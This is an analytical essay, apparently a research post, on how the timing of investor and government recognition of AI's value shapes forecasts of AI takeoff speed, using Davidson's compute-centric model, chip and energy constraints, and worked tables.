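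Better rules might do more than higher prices to get projects connected to the grid. According to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in 'new era' for energy, says IEA*, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections worldwide, most of them unrelated to AI. The IEA estimates that regulatory reform and better use of existing lines could connect 1,200 to 1,600 gigawatts of the more advanced projects. Regulators may therefore be among the groups whose recognition of AI matters most, even though they spend almost nothing on it.

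### China has the power but not the chips

China has plenty of electricity and can build power plants quickly, but its companies can't buy the best chips or the machines that make them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world's largest AI data centre had about that much in August 2024. By Epoch AI's count, the largest centre's capacity has since doubled every seven months, so Horinger has about 7% of the current leader's capacity.

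Huawei's chips also need more power for the same work. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power capacity to double by early 2028, but its computing power to rise by only 74%. China has enough energy to run these less efficient chips, but that doesn't make up for the lack of chips.

High-bandwidth memory is currently Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplied together, these figures give Nvidia a total lead of about 220 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028, so Huawei would remain far behind even if Chinese memory production grew quickly.

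More enthusiasm from Chinese investors would therefore add few advanced chips in the next couple of years, though the US government could add many by allowing exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than its own industry could produce until at least 2028. The article argues for keeping export controls, and a large gap supports that case, but Epoch AI's estimates also put Huawei far behind.

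Exports could also weaken Huawei's incentive to expand. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. Much of any new AI budget would then go to Nvidia, unless the government steered it towards domestic suppliers.

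The two countries' positions could change after 2030. The forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* suggests that China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits, by then, just as power shortages in the United States get worse. This is speculative, but with good chips and spare electricity, China could turn a sudden rise in AI spending into computing power much faster than the United States could.

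## How does the shape of recognition change predictions of takeoff?

Even when chips are scarce, a developer can train a much larger system by using a bigger share of the existing chips. This kind of growth needs no new factories, so it can be very fast, but it stops once a single training run uses as much of the world's computation as it practically can. The growth still possible before that limit is the room for scale-up. Developers use up most of this room before takeoff if investors recognise AI's value early, but use it during takeoff if recognition comes late.

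### How much room is left?

For the *Takeoff speeds report*, Drew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated how much computation the world's chips could do in a year. Separate graphics chips could do about 2 × 10^28 operations. Adding the graphics chips built into devices such as laptops doubled the figure, and adding ordinary processors, including those in phones, raised it to 2 × 10^29. Davidson thought these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

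He assumed that one run could use at most a tenth of the total, which put the limit between 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 operations, depending on which chips count. The largest known run in mid-2022 used about 2 × 10^24, three to four orders of magnitude below that limit. He expected the gap to narrow to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030.

The room for the largest training run to take up a greater share of AI computation has been shrinking quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold. The largest run's share therefore doubles every year, a continuous rate of about 69%, which is close to the 75% that Davidson expected only after wake-up. At the 69% rate, room for a tenfold increase would run out in 3.3 years.

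Some of the remaining room for larger training runs is inside individual companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, while the company spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. If OpenAI had put its other work aside, it could have used more than ten times as much computation for that model without buying more chips or needing outside investors to change their minds.

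### What room does to the length of takeoff

Suppose the effective compute gap is four orders of magnitude and AI does none of the research. Spending on chips grows at 22% a year, computation per dollar at 25% and algorithmic efficiency at 31%. These rates add up to 78%, or 0.34 orders of magnitude a year. While the largest run's share of the world's computation can still rise, it also grows at 75% a year, which raises the total to 153%, or 0.66 orders of magnitude a year.

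| Room left when takeoff starts | Years with a rising share | Years with a constant share | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.8 | 11.8 years |
| One order of magnitude | 3.1 | 5.8 | 8.9 years |
| Two orders of magnitude | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 years |

With two orders of magnitude of room, developers cross the gap just before the room runs out, so a third order of magnitude would make no difference. Davidson's similar calculation for one order of magnitude gives about eight years, because he uses a slightly faster rate, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, for the later stretch.

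Room matters most when the gap is small. A gap of two orders of magnitude takes 3.0 years to cross with at least one order of magnitude of room and 5.9 years with none. If a single buyer could increase the largest run a hundredfold in one go, that would cross the whole gap. In Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, rapid growth in the share of chips is central to takeoffs that last less than a year.

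He concludes from this that one sure way to prevent such a sudden takeoff is to make training runs much bigger before AI becomes very capable, so that there is no room left to scale them up when it does. He calls this conclusion counter-intuitive.

### Early spending brings the start forward

Suppose AI is four orders of magnitude short of being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and eight short of being able to do all of them. There are two orders of magnitude of room, and the growth rates are the same as before. The cases below differ only in when the largest run's share starts to rise.

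| Share starts to rise | AI can do 20% of tasks | AI can do all tasks | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 6.0 | Year 17.7 | 11.7 years |
| Year 5.8 | Year 8.9 | Year 17.7 | 8.9 years |
| Year 11.8 | Year 11.8 | Year 17.8 | 6.0 years |

Early spending nearly doubles the length of takeoff, but AI becomes able to do every task at almost the same time in all three cases. Developers need to make the same total progress and have the same room to increase spending, so spending earlier only changes which part of that progress is fast. In these cases, a six-year takeoff gives the world about as much time to prepare as a twelve-year one, but more of that time passes with weaker AI.

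That difference could still be important, because Davidson expects safety research to be particularly useful when researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. A long takeoff gives them more time with such systems.

Room also helps explain why Davidson's takeoff forecasts depend so much on how hard advanced AI is to build. When he lowered the median computation needed for full automation by five orders of magnitude, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. A smaller gap explains some of this drop. But if capable AI is easy to build, it also arrives while the largest run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips, which leaves more room to increase that share.

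### Recognition before takeoff or during it

In Davidson's simulations, wake-up usually happens shortly before takeoff starts. The *Monte Carlo analysis* published with the model gives a median date of mid-2036 for wake-up and early 2038, about 1.7 years later, for AI that could automate 20% of tasks.

The typical interval may be shorter than that, because the difference between two medians isn't the median difference. For example, subtracting the median dates for the start and end of takeoff gives 5.0 years, but the median length of takeoff is 2.9 years. If wake-up comes 1 to 1.7 years before takeoff starts, developers use up between a third and half of an order of magnitude of room in that time, and the rest during takeoff.

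Now suppose that recognition continues during takeoff, so that growth in the largest run's share rises evenly from zero to 75% over the first four years. With one order of magnitude of room, takeoff still lasts 8.9 years, because developers take longer to use the room but still use all of it before the end. The first two orders of magnitude of the gap take 4.0 years instead of 3.0, and the last two take 4.9 instead of 5.8.

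With two orders of magnitude of room, gradual recognition lengthens takeoff from 6.0 years to 7.0, because AI can do every task before developers have used all the room. A single switch two years into takeoff would have the same effect. In this example, the shape of recognition therefore affects the length of takeoff only if there is more room than developers can use before AI can do every task.

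Under staggered recognition, the path of takeoff depends on which group recognises AI's value first. AI developers and cloud companies decide how many chips go into one training run, so they can use up most of the room to enlarge runs before governments take much interest. But competing companies each train their own models, which leaves some of that room unused. A government that recognised AI's value halfway through takeoff could merge several companies' efforts into one run, which would speed up takeoff even if the world had no more chips.

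In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work suggested that takeoff could start at wake-up by default, so readers would have one less concept to remember. This would be simpler with a single switch, because staggered recognition would give takeoff a different starting date for each group of spenders.

### Chip research rewards early money

Extra spending on chip research has the opposite effect on takeoff from extra spending on training runs. Developers can use room for scale-up only once, but research accumulates, so chip research funded years before takeoff still improves chips when takeoff begins.

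In Davidson's model, the growth rate of computation per dollar is 5.2 times the growth rate of all the research spending accumulated so far. Suppose that annual spending has long grown at 5% and that wake-up raises this to 17%. If a is the old rate, b the new one and t the number of years since the change, the accumulated total grows at

exp(bt) / (1/a + (exp(bt) − 1)/b)

This starts at 5% and reaches 8.4% after five years, but only 11.8% after ten. Computation per dollar therefore grows at 26% a year at wake-up, 44% after five years and 61% after ten, and its growth rate eventually reaches 88%. Davidson puts the lag at more than ten years. The lag would be longer if researchers duplicated more of one another's work, or if new designs took time to reach production.

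If wake-up came at the start of a three-year takeoff, chips at the end would offer only 16% more computation per dollar than they would have without the wake-up. The next table shows how the improvement in computation per dollar during a five-year takeoff depends on when research spending speeds up.

| Growth in annual spending on chip research | Improvement during takeoff |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 3.7-fold |
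| 17% from the start of takeoff | 5.6-fold |
| 11% from five years before takeoff | 6.5-fold |
| 11% from five years before takeoff, then 17% from its start | 8.6-fold |
| 17% from five years before takeoff | 14-fold |

Partial recognition five years before takeoff, which raises spending growth only halfway, improves chips during takeoff more than full recognition when takeoff starts. A single-switch model in which spending growth rises only once everyone is convinced leaves out this effect. If chip designers recognise AI's value years before finance ministries do, the model will underestimate how fast chips are improving when takeoff begins.

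Software research is less sensitive to the date of wake-up, because wake-up raises growth in algorithmic efficiency only from 25% to 31%, and developers can run a better algorithm on chips they already own.

Early recognition therefore leaves less room for scale-up but makes chips improve faster. Replacing the constant 25% growth in computation per dollar with the research formula shows how the two effects combine. This example assumes room for a tenfold scale-up, with recognition coming either five years before AI can do 20% of tasks or exactly when it can. Years count from the earlier of the two recognition dates.

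| | Recognition five years early | Recognition at the 20% mark |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 20% of tasks | Year 5.0 | Year 8.5 |
| AI can do all tasks | Year 13.3 | Year 16.0 |
| Length of takeoff | 8.3 years | 7.5 years |

With constant chip progress, using up the room for spending growth early lengthens takeoff by three years. Better chips reduce that increase to less than one year and bring full automation forward by 2.7 years.

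### What changes when AI does the research

These examples leave out AI's contribution to research, which matters more than anything investors do in Davidson's best-guess scenario. His full simulation gives a takeoff of about 12 years without AI automation and about five with it.

The simplest version of his model, which leaves out some bottlenecks, treats research as a large number of tasks. If AI does a fraction f of them, the total input to software research is

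research input = (human labour)^(1−f) × (AI computation)^f

If AI does a fraction f of research tasks, research input grows at (1 − f) times the growth rate of human labour plus f times the growth rate of AI computation. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI that does a quarter of the tasks adds 25 percentage points. That equals the 25% growth Davidson expects in human spending on software research after wake-up, so once AI does more than about a quarter of the tasks, automation matters more than rising human investment.

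For chip research, the threshold is also about 25%. Human investment grows more slowly, at 17%, but laboratory equipment accounts for about 30% of the work and AI can't replace it. For chip production, which depends even more on physical capital, the threshold is about 45%. Davidson expects all these thresholds to be somewhat higher in practice, because tasks that AI can't yet do would hold up the rest. In a footnote, he suggests 35% for software.

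Wake-up comes when AI can do 6% of tasks in the whole economy, so human spending can be the main source of faster research for only a limited period. That period may end before takeoff starts, because research may be easier to automate than other work. Davidson guesses that AI would speed up research 1.8-fold if it did 40% of research tasks by then, and about 1.3-fold if it did only 20%.

Most of the acceleration in the simulations comes late. Ten years before AI can automate everything, computation per dollar doubles every 3.1 years in the median case. Five years before, the doubling time is still 2.7 years, but it falls to 1.2 years two years before full automation and to about four months one year before. If wake-up alone were enough to transform chip progress, the change would come earlier and more gradually.

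### When is recognition secondary?

Automation makes takeoff shorter, so a given amount of room saves fewer years. The earlier example, with constant growth rates and a gap of four orders of magnitude, can be extended by assuming that automation speeds up everything except growth in the largest run's share. The speed multiplier is one at the start of takeoff and about eight at the end, and it rises by the same proportion with each order of magnitude. This shortens a takeoff with no room from 11.8 years to 4.9, about the same reduction as in Davidson's simulation.

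| Room left when takeoff starts | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 years | 4.9 years |
| One order of magnitude | 8.9 years | 3.3 years |
| Two orders of magnitude | 6.0 years | 3.3 years |

The first order of magnitude of room now shortens takeoff by 1.6 years instead of 3.0, which is still a third of its length. The second barely shortens it, because AI crosses the gap before developers can use that room.

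If AI speeds up research, recognition may matter less for how long takeoff lasts and more for when it ends. In the earlier example with two orders of magnitude of room, early and late spending led to full automation at almost the same time. Now suppose AI starts to speed up research once it can do 20% of tasks. If the largest run's share starts to rise in year 0, AI reaches the 20% mark in year 6.0 and can do all tasks by year 10.9. If the share starts to rise only at the 20% mark, full automation comes in year 15.1, about four years later, because AI starts helping with research later.

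Davidson's comparison with Bio Anchors suggests that, in his model, AI's help before full automation brings the forecast forward by about six years, and faster growth in the share of world output spent on a training run by about two.

His analysis of which inputs most affect the length of takeoff supports the same conclusion. The computation needed for full automation matters most, followed by the size of the gap and then by how much researchers get in one another's way as their numbers grow. The growth rates of investment aren't among his top seven inputs. However, the analysis varies one input at a time while keeping the others at their best-guess values. The reviewer objected that this could mislead if an input matters more when the others are different, as room for scale-up does when the gap is small.

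Automation also depends on spending, because AI systems that do research need chips. In the Full Takeoff Model, wake-up causes the world to set aside a fast-growing share of its computation for these systems. If companies hesitated, AI's ability to do research tasks would have much less effect. The 100% growth in effective compute used to calculate the thresholds also comes partly from bigger budgets.

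Recognition would stay important for longer if automated research ran into limits. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that research is hard to divide into parallel tasks, which could delay runaway progress even with millions of virtual researchers. This is the same problem as the third item in Davidson's ranking. If a million AI researchers mostly repeat one another's work, bigger training runs and more chips will account for more of the speed of takeoff.

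### How later models treat spending

An update of the Full Takeoff Model, posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2025, keeps wake-up but replaces several inputs. With Epoch AI's figures, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, which moves the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The update also assumes that AI could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024, and the two changes together move the forecast to late 2028.

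A gap of four orders of magnitude takes 3.7 years to cross at 12-fold growth a year, even if AI gives no help. In the update, spending on training grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that spending stopped growing while everything else grew at the same rate as before, it would take 5.9 years to cross the gap, so a forecast with these faster inputs still depends heavily on whether investors keep raising their budgets.

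The update's treatment of wake-up is inconsistent. In its central scenario, most of society wakes up to advanced AI in 2026, and investment surges into chips, energy and AI companies. But in the calculations behind the scenario, wake-up doesn't speed up growth in training computation. That growth slows from 2025 onwards, because continuing the trend would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres by about 2030. Actual spending has so far been closer to the scenario, since growth in the hyperscalers' capital expenditure hasn't slowed.

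The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, divides progress into three stages: AI automates coding, then it automates research taste (the judgement to choose good experiments), and then an intelligence explosion follows. Each stage begins with a change in AI's abilities, not in investors' recognition of AI. This makes sense if automation is the main driver of progress, but coding and research taste still need computing power, so the speed of each stage depends on someone continuing to pay for it.

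Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends current trends in investment and computing to 2030 without a recognition event. *GATE* has no such event either, because its planner knows AI's value from the start. *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trends might break, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and substantial automation of research. In Davidson's model a change in investors' beliefs can only speed up spending, whereas in *AI in 2030* it could also end the boom.

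None of these forecasts isolates how the shape of recognition affects takeoff. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes four published analyses of the Full Takeoff Model (two sets of random simulations, a ranking of inputs and a comparison of timelines), but none compares a single switch with gradual and staggered recognition. Users of the interactive version can change the wake-up threshold and the growth rates, but every group of spenders still wakes up on the same date. A fair comparison would give each group its own date while keeping the weighted average date and everything else the same. It would report when AI reaches 20% and 100% of tasks, and the time between them.
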